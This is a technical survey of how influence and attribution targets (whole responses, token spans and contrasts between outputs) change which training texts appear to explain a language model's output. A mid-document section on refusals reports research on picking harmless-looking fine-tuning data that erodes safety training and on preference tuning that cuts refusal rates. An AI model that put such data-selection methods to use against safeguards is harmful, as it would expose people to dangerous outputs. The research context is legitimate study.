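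Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model processes words it has already read mainly in its lower layers and works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. If so, training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" would change how the model reads the name, but not how likely it is to produce the name.

Later experiments suggest that the low score was accurate, though someone who regards the two sentences as the same fact might take it for a failure of the method. In his talk, Grosse describes how other researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts stated in one order and tested it on the reverse order. The probabilities it gave to the right answers were no better than chance, a result now known as the reversal curse.

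### Facts and worked solutions

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) also used the whole response as the target, including any steps the model wrote out before its answer. They compared how models answer factual questions with how they solve simple math problems, ranking 5 million pretraining documents for 40 questions of each kind. They used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. To compare responses of different lengths, they divided each document's score by the response's negative log-probability.

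For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the math questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. Missing data does not fully explain the low math figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500. The top documents for math questions more often showed a method than an answer. For example, documents with the formula for the slope of a line, or code for it, were in the smaller model's top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions.

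Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models solve these problems by applying procedures rather than by looking up answers. But the choice of target may account for part of the difference between these problems and factual questions. The name and height make up much of a response about the tallest mountain, whereas the final "21" is a few tokens among dozens in a worked solution to (7 − 4) × 7. A document that contains "3 × 7 = 21" can strongly affect the probabilities of only a few tokens in that solution, while a document that sets out similar steps can affect most of them. Tracing the numbers alone would show how much the choice of target matters.

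Ruis and colleagues tested whether similar wording explained their results. They wrote control questions that looked like the math problems but needed no reasoning, such as one that states a line's slope and then asks for it. In the smaller model, the document scores for two real slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, while those for a slope question and this control had a correlation of 0.05. Shared wording therefore explains little of the agreement between slope questions. For linear equations, however, they attributed most of the agreement to superficial features.

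They also checked that the target was relevant to accuracy. When they removed high-scoring examples from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model, its accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

Even for factual questions, the most influential texts need not state the fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) studies a model with 8 billion parameters and reports that BM25 was still better than gradient methods at finding texts that state a fact, partly because other kinds of text can influence the answer. The influential texts and the texts that state the fact overlapped more as models improved.

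### Answer format against subject matter

Xia and colleagues claimed that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples that call for the same reasoning as the target task. In one of their illustrations, the target is a question in Bengali about a passage of text. BM25 picked out Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, while LESS picked out an English example that also involved answering a question about a passage. But in both the Bengali question and the English example, the answer is a short phrase taken from the passage, so the illustration cannot show whether LESS responded to the reasoning or to the answer format.

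Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated form from content. They took five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school math, science and predicting the output of computer code, and rewrote each benchmark's questions for seven answer formats. Two were binary judgments (True/False and Yes/No), four were choices between labeled options (A–D, a–d, W–Z and 1–4), and one was JSON, a structured data format. This gave 35 datasets, and any two could share a benchmark, a type of format, both or neither.

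The researchers computed the gradient of the average loss on the answer tokens for each of 64 examples from each dataset. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers, so that datasets would not look alike just because their answers used the same tokens. They then averaged the cosines between the gradients of one dataset's examples and those of another's.

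Some datasets have noisier gradients than others, which lowers their cosines with everything. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues divided the average cosine between two datasets by a measure of how consistent each one is:

alignment(A, B) = average cosine between A and B / √(average cosine within A × average cosine within B)

For example, if the average cosine is 0.08 between two datasets, 0.25 within one and 0.16 within the other, the alignment is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.

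The gradients of datasets from different benchmarks had an alignment of about 0.4 when the datasets shared an answer format. When the same benchmark was put in two types of format, the alignment was about 0.0, no more than for datasets with nothing in common. For example, the gradient of a math question answered with a letter was more similar to that of a trivia question answered with a letter than to that of the same math question in true-or-false form. Format mattered more than the benchmark in all eight models tested, which came from four families and had between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters. This held from early in pretraining through the end of fine-tuning.

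Kim and colleagues then examined the data that LESS had selected for the target tasks MMLU, BBH and TydiQA (questions about passages in nine languages). They sorted the examples by answer format and divided each format's share of the selection by its share of the whole pool of about 270,000 examples. For every task, the target's format had the highest ratio.

| Target task | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Over-selection | Approximate share of the selection |
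|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Reasoning, then an answer | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA | A short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

The ratio for BBH depends on how one labels the examples. The sorting rules missed many worked solutions in one source. Counting everything from that source as reasoning lowers the ratio to 1.7, which is still the highest for that task.

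Despite the ratio of 3.7, letter answers made up only about 3 percent of the selection for MMLU, because they were so rare in the pool. The larger change was in long answers, which fell from 68 percent of the pool to roughly 14 percent of the selection. This is consistent with Xia and colleagues' finding that, even with cosines, the examples LESS chose for MMLU averaged 15 tokens, against 105 for random ones. They also noted that LESS drew mostly on one source for MMLU, which they thought natural because MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions.

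### Whether form is an error

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on data in the right format often improves benchmark scores. They say they refute an interpretation of LESS, "not its measured gains". With a model of 7 billion parameters, LESS did beat random selection by 3.7 percentage points on MMLU and 3.5 points on TydiQA. Format probably helps because a correct answer can still lose the point if the model writes a paragraph where the test expects a letter.

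For a whole-response target, form is a true part of what made the string likely. The probability of a response is the probability that the model writes something of that form, times the probability of this particular response given the form:

log p(response) = log p(form) + log p(response | form)

A training text can raise either term. Text A raises the first, so its high score is correct even though the text does not explain the mistake about Canada. The ranking can be useful for choosing data that raise a test score but misleading for finding the source of a false belief.

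These methods may give form more weight than it deserves, because neither LESS nor the measurements by Kim and colleagues account for curvature. Many training texts push a model toward common formats, so the loss probably curves sharply in those directions, and an influence function would then shrink their contribution. Grosse and colleagues found that, for the same queries, their influence functions turned up texts whose wording clearly overlapped with the query, while the top texts from plain gradient dot products had no noticeable connection to it.

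The responses that Kim and colleagues studied were also unusually short. When the whole response is "B", almost all of the subject matter is in the prompt, and the target is little more than the probability of a letter. A response several paragraphs long contains more subject matter of its own, so its gradient may depend less on format. The experiment covers only question answering in English, and its only structured format is JSON.

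Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether selection would follow content more closely if every example in the pool had the same answer format. Researchers can do this with a fine-tuning set, but nobody can reformat the pretraining data of a finished model. Researchers looking for the source of the claim about Canada in such a model have to change the target instead, either by tracing fewer words or by subtracting the log-probability of another output with the same form.

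## One part of the response as the target

A researcher who wants to explain only part of a response can use a span target, which is the log-probability of chosen words in the response, given everything before them. In the cheese example, the obvious word to choose is "Canada". The target is then the log-probability that the model writes "Canada" after the question and the words "Caciocavallo was created in". If the span has several tokens, the target adds up their log-probabilities:

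span target = sum over the chosen tokens of log p(token | prompt and all earlier tokens)

The gradient for the whole response was (4, 2, 1). Suppose "Canada" contributes (0, 2, 1) and the other words contribute (4, 0, 0). The first entry, for sentence form, is zero for "Canada" because the model has already written "was created in" by then.

| Training text | Score for the other words | Score for "Canada" | Score for the whole response |
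|---|---|---|---|
| A, a sentence of the same form | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| B, a list of foods with their countries | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C, a false record about this cheese | 4 | 3 | 7 |

With "Canada" as the target, the sentence about basketball drops from first place to last, and the list of countries ranks first. The false record still doesn't rank first, because "Canada" is measured against every other token the model could have written there, including "1891" and "the". Any text that makes the model more likely to name a country therefore makes "Canada" more likely. Text C gets 2 of its 3 points for making a country name more likely and only 1 for linking this cheese to Canada.

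The scores in each row add up because influence scores are linear in the target. Cosines would not add up. For text B, the cosine is 0.45 with the other words and 0.80 with "Canada", but 0.78 with the whole response.

### What the earlier words hold fixed

A span target takes the earlier words as given. Suppose the model wrote "Caciocavallo, a Canadian cheese, was created in Canada." The mistake starts at "Canadian", which makes "Canada" almost certain later in the sentence. The top training texts for "Canada" might then be ones that taught the model to keep a sentence consistent. The training text with the false claim would matter mainly for "Canadian".

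A nearly certain word also has a small gradient. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write this as:

gradient of log p = (1 − p) × gradient of log(p / (1 − p))

The factor 1 − p is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5, but only 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. If the span is a single, nearly certain token, the factor shrinks every training example's score by the same proportion. The ranking of the examples stays the same, but it only explains why that token followed the ones before it.

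It can be hard to tell by reading a response where it could have gone another way. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) looked for such places in responses from GPT-3.5. At each token, the researchers substituted other likely tokens, generated many continuations and recorded the final answers. For one question, the most common answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when it suddenly switched to a wrong one, Mia Sara. Someone who traced only the name at the end of that response to training data would miss the step that led to it.

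Bigelow and colleagues found many of these "forking tokens", including punctuation marks and a choice between "that" and "who". Token probabilities are not enough to identify them. A model may be about equally likely to write "created" or "made", but if both lead to "Canada", the choice does not matter to someone explaining the error.

### A refusal settled by its first words

Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with "I cannot help with that request." The model had a 0.60 probability of opening with "I cannot", and otherwise would probably have opened with "Sure". After "I cannot", the probability of "help with that request" was 0.98.

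Now take two training texts. One is a fine-tuning example in which an assistant declines to explain how to break into a house. A little more weight on it raises the probability of the opening from 0.60 to 0.66. The other is a letter from a company's customer service department, which raises the probability of the remaining words from 0.98 to 0.99. These changes in probability, which are invented, give the following changes in log-probability:

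| Training text | "I cannot" | "help with that request" | Whole refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of declining a dangerous request | 0.095 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Customer service letter | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A researcher might choose "help with that request" as the span because it looks like the substance of the refusal. The letter would then get all the credit, although it didn't affect whether the model refused.

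Real refusals can work much like this. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The model's base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses 68.6 percent of the time, but only 2.1 percent when they made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

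They suggest that models already learn in pretraining to keep refusing once a refusal has begun. If so, the choice of span could also change which stage of training a refusal is traced to. The opening of an assistant's refusal would tend to trace back to fine-tuning examples, and the rest to ordinary pretraining text.

To find harmless-looking fine-tuning data that weakens a model's safety training, He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, compared the gradients of candidate examples with those of harmful responses, using only the first ten tokens of each response. They found these gradients more informative, since the first few tokens often show whether a model is declining. After fine-tuning on 100 examples chosen this way from one dataset, a model complied with 66.5 percent of harmful requests, against 13 percent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. However,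 they also favored examples whose gradients were unlike those of safe responses, so the result does not show how much the ten-token limit helped.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used whole texts for a similar purpose in *Follow the Gradient*. They found cutting texts short effective in a preliminary test on math problems, but considered it risky and unlikely to work for longer documents. Models trained on their filtered data resisted attacks better than models trained on data filtered with their implementation of He and colleagues' method. The two filters differed in several ways, however, so this result doesn't establish how many tokens to use.

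The best span also depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" opens most refusals and almost no compliant answers, according to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). But *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that models that write out their reasoning before answering favor openings such as "Okay" whether or not they go on to refuse, so the first token of the reasoning would be a poor target. Even in ordinary chat models, the opening may not capture the whole behavior. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) finds that when fine-tuning weakens safety, it changes the first few tokens most, but also some later ones.

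### The source of a stated confidence

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied what shapes the confidence a model states in its answers. They asked a model a question and then gave it a 21-word instruction to state the probability that its answer was correct. Their method, TracVC, used BM25 to find ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the instruction and the stated confidence. It then scored each text by the cosine similarity between its gradient and a target gradient.

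The main result comes from comparing each text about the content with each text about confidence. It is the number of pairs in which the content text scores higher, divided by the number in which it scores lower. For OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, this ratio was 0.78, meaning the content text scored higher in about 44 percent of the pairs. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it was 1.42, or about 59 percent. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the larger model may be imitating the language of confidence instead of basing its confidence on relevant content.

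However, the target was the gradient of the loss on the question, the answer, the instruction and the stated confidence together, rather than on the confidence alone. A training text could therefore score well by making the instruction more probable, even if it had no effect on the number the model gave.

The choice of parameters makes this more likely. TracVC uses only the gradient for the input embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into numbers. A text's gradient for these parameters is zero except at the tokens in the text, so two texts can match only through tokens they share. The instruction uses the word "probability" twice, and BM25 had picked the confidence texts partly because they share words with the instruction.

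Xia, Schoenegger and Roth repeated the calculation without the stated confidence. The ratio for OLMo2-13B fell only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75, or about one percentage point in the share of pairs won. They take this as evidence that the method is robust to variations in stated confidence.

The calculations with and without the confidence could also agree because the confidence contributed little to the target. It is a short number at the end of a much longer text. The calculation without it cannot measure influence on the number, so if the two agree, both may mostly be measuring influence on the question, answer and instruction. The agreement does not prove this, since the same training texts could affect both the instruction and the number.

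A span target could distinguish between the two readings. The researchers would take the gradient of the log-probability of the stated number alone, with the question, answer and instruction held fixed, and score the same twenty texts again. If the ratio stayed near 0.78, their conclusion about confidence would be much stronger. If it changed substantially, the original ratio would mostly reflect the surrounding text. They cannot get this result by subtracting the published scores, because those scores are cosines. They could also fine-tune the model on the top-ranked texts and see whether its stated confidence changes.

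### Tokens in the output and tokens in the training text

Papers use "token-level" to mean either choosing which tokens of the output to explain, as a span target does, or locating the parts of a training text that produce its influence. Without normalization, an influence score is a sum over every pairing of an output token with a training token, so a researcher can do either or both. In the cheese example, a researcher could ask which words of the false record made the model more likely to write "Canada".

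Grosse and colleagues located influence within training texts in two ways. The simpler way splits a text's gradient into terms, one for each token position. But each term depends on the tokens before and after its position, so it does not measure the influence of that token alone. The terms are also offset by one token, because the model predicts each token from the position before it. If "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the method highlights "President".

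Their other method estimates what would happen if a token were missing from the training text. The model learns to predict each token and also uses it as context for predicting later ones. Erasing a token as a prediction target means dropping its term from the loss, while erasing it as context means setting the numbers that represent it to zero. When the target was "hydrogen and oxygen" after "Water is composed of", the most influential training text was a passage about hydrogen cars. The most influential word in that passage was "hydrogen" as a prediction target and "water" as context.

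Choosing the right span of the output does not help if the relevant words in a training document barely affect that document's score. Yu and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning a model on invented facts and tracing its single-token answers. Once the model has learned a fact, it confidently predicts the words that state it, so those words have small gradients and contribute little to an average over the whole document. Yu and colleagues replaced each training token's log-probability with its log-odds and kept only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one test with plain gradient dot products, this raised the share of supporting documents found from 1 percent to 100 percent.

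The log-odds change also helped on an existing fact-tracing benchmark, where Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With one attribution method, TRAK, accuracy fell by 40 percent with log-odds and by 8 percent without. Keeping only the top ten token scores made less difference there. IF-Guide, a method for making models less toxic, also scores tokens within training texts.

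*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes DABGO, a method that supports attribution "at arbitrary granularity". The granularity is that of the training data, since the target is always the whole generated text. DABGO makes two copies of a model and trains one to make the generated text more probable and the other to make it less probable. It then ranks training texts by how much their loss differs between the copies. Comparing the loss token by token shows which words of a training text differ most.

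In one example, a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts wrote that ancient Rome was a civilization "centered on the city of Rome". DABGO's top training text contained that exact phrase, which had the largest token scores. In a test on novels, where style mattered more, the top text for a battlefield story was a passage from the same book as the prompt. The highlighted words included "I", "flag" and "bullets".

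Berdoz and colleagues tested the ranking of whole texts by removing the top-ranked texts for four outputs and retraining. The loss on those outputs rose more than when they removed the texts that other methods chose. They did not test the token scores this way, and they say the causal role of the highlighted words is unproven. The scores also ignore signs, so a highlighted word may have made the output less likely.

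The highlighted words also don't show which part of the output a training text explains. The passage about Rome may rank first because it shares a phrase with the output, even if the model learned to call Rome a civilization from other texts. To find those texts, one would have to train the two copies on the word "civilization" alone, given the words before it.

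## The difference between two outputs as the target

Tracing "Canada" alone still put the list of foods and countries first, because that target compares "Canada" with every other token the model could have written. A researcher who wants to know why the model named Canada rather than Italy can subtract the log-probability of the answer the model did not give. This is the contrastive target:

contrastive target = log p(actual output | prompt) − log p(foil | prompt)

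The target is the log probability of the actual output minus that of an alternative output, called the foil. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it depends only on how many times more probable the actual output is than the foil. The target is log 3, or about 1.10, whether the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02 or 0.6 and 0.2.

Because influence scores are linear in the target, the contrastive score is the difference between two ordinary ones:

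contrastive score = influence on the actual output − influence on the foil

In the cheese example, the foil could be "Caciocavallo was created in Italy", with "Italy" contributing (0, 2, −1) to its gradient. The 2 would mean that "Italy", like "Canada", becomes more likely when the model leans toward naming a country, and the −1 would mean that it becomes less likely when the model links this cheese to Canada. Subtracting (0, 2, −1) from the (0, 2, 1) for "Canada" leaves (0, 0, 2).

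| Training text | Score for the answer "Canada" | Score for the answer "Italy" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a sentence of the same form | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| B, a list of foods with their countries | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C, a false record about this cheese | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Only the false record gets a positive score. The contrast also gives the correct sign to texts that contradict the mistake. A true record about caciocavallo might have the gradient (1, 1, −1). It would score 5 with the whole response as the target and 1 with "Canada" as the target. Both scores are positive, as if the record had helped cause the error, because it also teaches the sentence form and the habit of naming a country. Its contrastive score is negative, at −2.

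Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, used this subtraction to trace errors in generated text. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, had applied the same idea to the words of a prompt. They found, for example, that "dog" in "Can you stop the dog from" raises the model's preference for "barking" over "crying". *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) continues that line of work. It traces a model's preference for a wrong token over a right one back to the model's input and internal states, and finds the results informative for only some failures.

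### Which shared words cancel

Suppose two outputs begin with the same words u, then differ in one place, where one has a and the other has f, and then end with the same words v. Writing each log-probability as a sum and subtracting gives:

log p(u, a, v) − log p(u, f, v) = [log p(a | u) − log p(f | u)] + [log p(v | u, a) − log p(v | u, f)]

The opening words u cancel because the model predicts them from the same context in both outputs, so they contribute the same value and gradient to each. Tracing only the country names would therefore give the same contrastive scores. Text A affects only the opening words, so its score in the table drops to exactly zero. Text B also affects the country names, but it raises "Canada" and "Italy" by the same amount, so that part of its influence cancels too.

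The closing words v remain in the difference because the model predicts them from different contexts. If both answers went on to say "and is made from cow's milk", a text about Canadian dairy farms might make those words more probable after "Canada" than after "Italy". The text would then get a positive score without having taught the model anything about where the cheese comes from. If a text makes the closing words more probable by the same amount in both contexts, that effect still cancels.

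A researcher can avoid this by ending both outputs at the first place where they differ. The target is then the difference between two span targets. But this also discards any relevant text that comes later, such as a second sentence where the model elaborates on its mistake.

### Why two possible outputs hide the difference

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. To turn the logits into probabilities, it exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the results. When two outputs differ in a single next token, that sum is the same for both, so the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between the two tokens' logits. This difference is called the logit margin, m.

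If "Canada" and "Italy" were the only possible outputs, with p the probability of "Canada", then p would equal 1/(1 + e^−m), and the three candidate targets would have these gradients:

gradient of log p(Canada) = (1 − p) × gradient of m

gradient of log p(Italy) = −p × gradient of m

gradient of the contrastive target = gradient of m

All three lie along one line. With p = 0.8, the multipliers are 0.2, −0.8 and 1, so a text that scores 10 on the contrastive target scores 2 on "Canada" and −8 on "Italy". Tracing "Canada" therefore ranks texts in the same order as the contrastive target, and tracing "Italy" reverses that order.

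With more outputs, the log-probability of "Canada" depends on all of its rivals:

gradient of log p(Canada) = (1 − p) × (gradient of Canada's logit − average gradient of the other logits)

The average weights each rival by its probability. The contrastive target replaces this average with the gradient of the "Italy" logit, which generally points in a different direction. Suppose the model gives "Canada" a probability of 50 percent, "Italy" 30 percent and "1891" 20 percent. A text like B might halve the probability of "1891" and divide the freed 10 points between the two countries in proportion to their probabilities, so that "Canada" rises to 56.25 percent and "Italy" to 33.75 percent. Both countries are now more likely, but "Canada" is still five-thirds as likely as "Italy", so the contrastive target is unchanged.

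The two targets nearly agree when the output and its foil together hold almost all of the probability, so a contrast adds little in that case.

Early research on attribution mostly concerned classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Ladhak and colleagues say this is why contrastive influence had received little attention, since with two classes, or a few, making the right answer more probable must make the wrong one less probable. Strictly, this is true only with two classes. With three or more, two classes can both become more probable while another becomes less so, as the example with "1891" shows.

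Park and colleagues faced the same issue when they extended TRAK from two classes to many. With two classes, their target was the raw logit. For c classes, they considered splitting the task into c² pairwise comparisons, which would have meant a million for ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes. They chose the log-odds of the correct class instead. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses the same target for its classifiers but the ordinary training loss for GPT-2, a language model.

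Log-odds compare an output with all other outputs combined, so they rank the training texts in the same order as the log-probability does. To change the ranking, a researcher has to compare the output with a specific foil, or with a group of foils that excludes some of the other outputs.

### Promoting one output or suppressing the other

A training text can get a high contrastive score by making the actual output more likely or by making the foil less likely. It can also change both probabilities in the same direction, but by different amounts. In the cheese example, text C raises the log-probability of "Canada" by 3 and that of "Italy" by 1, because it teaches the model both to name a country and which country to name.

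A web page about a dairy in Ontario that makes caciocavallo might link the cheese to Canada but push the model away from answering with the name of a country, so that its gradient is (0, −2, 1). The page would then change the log-probability of "Canada" by −3 and that of "Italy" by −5. Its contrastive score would be 2, the same as the false record's, yet removing the page would make the model output "Canada" more often.

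A similar problem arises in activation patching, a way to study a model's internal workings by replacing some of its activations with those from another prompt and observing how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss a prompt that begins "John and Mary went to the store" and should end with "Mary". They recommend measuring the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", because parts of the model that only make names in general more likely don't affect it. When measures disagree, they trust this one most.

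They also warn that the difference can improve because the wrong answer became less likely, and they advise checking each answer separately. They worry most about changes that simply damage the model. Damage pushes the probabilities closer together, and an answer that the model confidently preferred can lose the most probability. In the cheese example, a garbled training text that made the model less sure of everything could narrow the gap between "Canada" and "Italy". It would then get a negative contrastive score, just like a true record about the cheese.

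The contrast also doesn't measure what happens to any other output. The clearest evidence of how much this can matter comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of fine-tuning models on human preferences. DPO trains a model to increase the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred response and a rejected one, so its training objective is effectively a contrastive target.

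Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained models this way on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became more likely. The difference between "No" and "Never" still grew in the intended direction.

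Their explanation is that the model represents "No" and "Never" by similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they have in common. What remains can point toward unrelated tokens or tokens with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues found the same effect in a more realistic setting, when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some responses to unsafe requests over others. Its refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful responses.

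These experiments involved many training steps, while an influence score describes a very small change, but the same arithmetic limits what a researcher can predict from a contrastive score. Removing the false record should make "Canada" less likely relative to "Italy", but it might also make the model more likely to answer "France". Reporting the influence on each output alongside their difference requires no extra gradients and shows which of the two changed in likelihood. Detecting a shift to "France" would still require checking the model's other answers.

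### Normalizing before or after the subtraction

Tracing the difference between two outputs still requires adjusting for the size of training gradients, because a text with a very large gradient can have a large component in the direction that separates the two outputs.

Dividing by the length of that gradient does no harm, but dividing by the length of each output's own gradient before subtracting can even reverse the sign. Suppose, in a model with two parameters, that the actual output has the gradient (6, 8), of length 10, and the foil has (4, 3), of length 5. Take a training text with the gradient (1, 0):

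| | Actual output | Foil | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Cosine | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The training text raises the actual output more than it raises the foil. The difference between the cosines suggests the opposite, because the foil's shorter gradient makes the text's effect on it look larger. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting the gradients first and normalizing afterward. The gradient of the difference is (2, 5), and its cosine with the training text is about 0.37, which has the right sign.

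In a 2026 test with minimal pairs, Sindlinger and colleagues used Ladhak's contrast and subtracted cosines. Subtracting cosines is riskiest when one output is much more probable than the other, because the two outputs' gradients then tend to differ in length.

Averaging over the number of tokens causes a different problem, because the shared opening words no longer cancel when the outputs differ in length. Text A has an influence of 12 on the words "Caciocavallo was created in". If the actual answer had 8 tokens and the foil had 10, A would get a score of 12/8 − 12/10 = 0.3 instead of 0, just because the foil was longer. Without averaging, though, a longer foil tends to be less probable for reasons unrelated to its content. When Sindlinger and colleagues compared sentences to see which one a model preferred, they kept the plain sums. They note that averaging would only replace a bias toward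 shorter sentences with one that depends on how the tokenizer splits words, for example if it splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" as one.

### Planted errors in news summaries

Ladhak and colleagues wanted to find the training examples that teach a summarization model to write things the article does not support. To know the right answer in advance, they planted errors involving four pairs of places in XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. For example, when England appeared in both an article and its summary, they changed it to China in the summary with 50% probability.

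| Place in the article | Place in the altered summary | Altered examples | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | China | 2,383 | 1.17% |
| Wales | Scotland | 1,881 | 0.92% |
| Australia | France | 722 | 0.35% |
| London | Belfast | 1,234 | 0.61% |

They then trained a BART-base model on the altered data and, for each error, collected five of its summaries that contained it. For the foil, they put the correct place back and changed nothing else. One altered summary begins "China have reached the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup". Here the error is the first word, so nearly all the shared words come after it and would cancel only in part.

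Their method, Contrastive Error Attribution (CEA), has two other parts besides the contrast. The first replaces the dot product of gradients. Starting from the trained model, CEA makes two copies, trains one for a few steps on the corrected summaries and the other on the erroneous ones, and compares their losses on each training example:

score = loss under the corrected copy − loss under the erroneous copy

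If correcting the model makes a training example harder to predict, the model probably learned the error from that example. For very small steps, each copy moves along the gradient of the log-probability of its own summaries, so the gap between the copies is proportional to the difference between those gradients. This makes the score proportional to a plain gradient dot product with the contrastive target. DABGO, described earlier, also trains two copies, but it pushes one toward an output and the other away from the same output, so it has no foil.

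The second addition is a classifier. CEA trains a separate neural network to tell the 500 highest-scoring training examples from the 500 lowest-scoring ones, then uses it to score the whole training set. This can smooth out noise in individual scores and find altered examples that resemble the ones near the top.

Ladhak and colleagues scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 if every altered example ranks above every unaltered one. Averaged over the four swaps, CEA scored 93.15, BM25 (which matches words) 12.91, TracIn 3.21, and a random order 0.77.

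TracIn's poor result is unsurprising, since its target covered the whole summary. Most of the words in "China have reached the quarter-finals" concern football, so many ordinary sports reports make that summary more probable. The test also strongly favored a contrast, because each foil undid exactly the swap that the researchers had planted. Someone tracing a natural error has to guess which alternative matters.

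### How much of the gain comes from the contrast

For the London–Belfast swap, Ladhak and colleagues removed parts of CEA and also added parts to TracIn.

| Method | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|
| CEA | 96.40 |
| CEA without the classifier | 86.47 |
| CEA without the contrast | 17.72 |
| TracIn with the contrast and the classifier | 86.83 |
| TracIn | 2.05 |

The contrast matters most. Removing it lowers the result by 79 points, while removing the classifier lowers it by 10. The result without the contrast, 17.72, may come from a version that also lacks the classifier, since the discussion mentions a version without either and the table has no other row for it. If so, the contrast accounts for 69 of the 79 points and the classifier for the other 10.

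Training steps contribute less. With the contrast and the classifier in place, they do about 10 points better than TracIn's gradient products. The experiment does not test TracIn with only the contrast added, so it does not show how much changing the target alone would improve an ordinary gradient method.

The classifier can matter more on harder cases. For Wales and Scotland, CEA scored about 68 without it and 90 with it. Without the classifier, using 15 erroneous summaries instead of 5 raised the score to only 72.

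Even without the contrast, an altered London–Belfast example outranked a randomly chosen unaltered one about 93 percent of the time. But there were roughly 200,000 unaltered examples, so about 15,000 of them ranked above the average altered example. With the full method, fewer than 600 did. The scores without the contrast carried some information about the error, but not enough to bring the altered examples to the top of the list, which is the part a person would read.

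### Retraining after removing natural errors

Ladhak and colleagues also applied CEA to errors that were already in the data. Summaries from *The New York Times* often name people who do not appear in the article, such as the critic who wrote it, and a model trained on them learns to invent names. The researchers took 20 generated summaries with invented names and deleted the names to make the foils, so "Michael Mewshaw travel article on Naples" became "Travel article on Naples". They then removed the highest-ranked training examples, retrained the model and measured how often it still named people who were not in the article.

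| Method of choosing examples to remove | Examples removed | Invented names | Overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86% | 41.16 |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.81% | 43.67 |
| CEA | 20,000 | 11.90% | 43.82 |
| CEA | 50,000 | 5.24% | 42.51 |
| Automatic name checker | 23,000 | 7.14% | 44.94 |

Removing 50,000 examples chosen by CEA cut the rate by about 70 percent. That was more than the automatic checker achieved, but it took over twice as many deletions and reduced the overlap with the reference summaries by about two points. The checker also misses some names. For example, CEA flagged a summary that begins "Jon Pareles reviews performance by Devo", but the checker did not recognize Pareles as a person.

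The retrained model's outputs were much like the foils. The original model had written that Ben Brantley reviewed a play, but the real reviewer was Peter Marks. The retrained model wrote "Review of David Marshall Grant's new play". It had learned to leave the reviewer out, as the researchers had done by hand in their 20 examples.

The other test used E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions written from structured data such as price, location and food. Some descriptions omit a detail or invent one. Using five corrected examples, CEA reduced the retrained model's rate of such errors from 6.08 to 2.76 percent. TracIn reduced it to 5.08 percent after removing the same number of training examples, and handwritten rules for this dataset reduced it to 1.43 percent.

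CEA was far less accurate at finding natural errors than planted ones. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 44.72 on the news summaries, compared with 20.99 for TracIn and 17.75 for a random order. On the restaurant descriptions it was 71.60, compared with 65.79 for TracIn and 50.49 for a random order. Both retraining tests used only the full method, not a version without the contrast, so the training steps and the classifier may account for a larger share of these gains than they did in the London–Belfast test.

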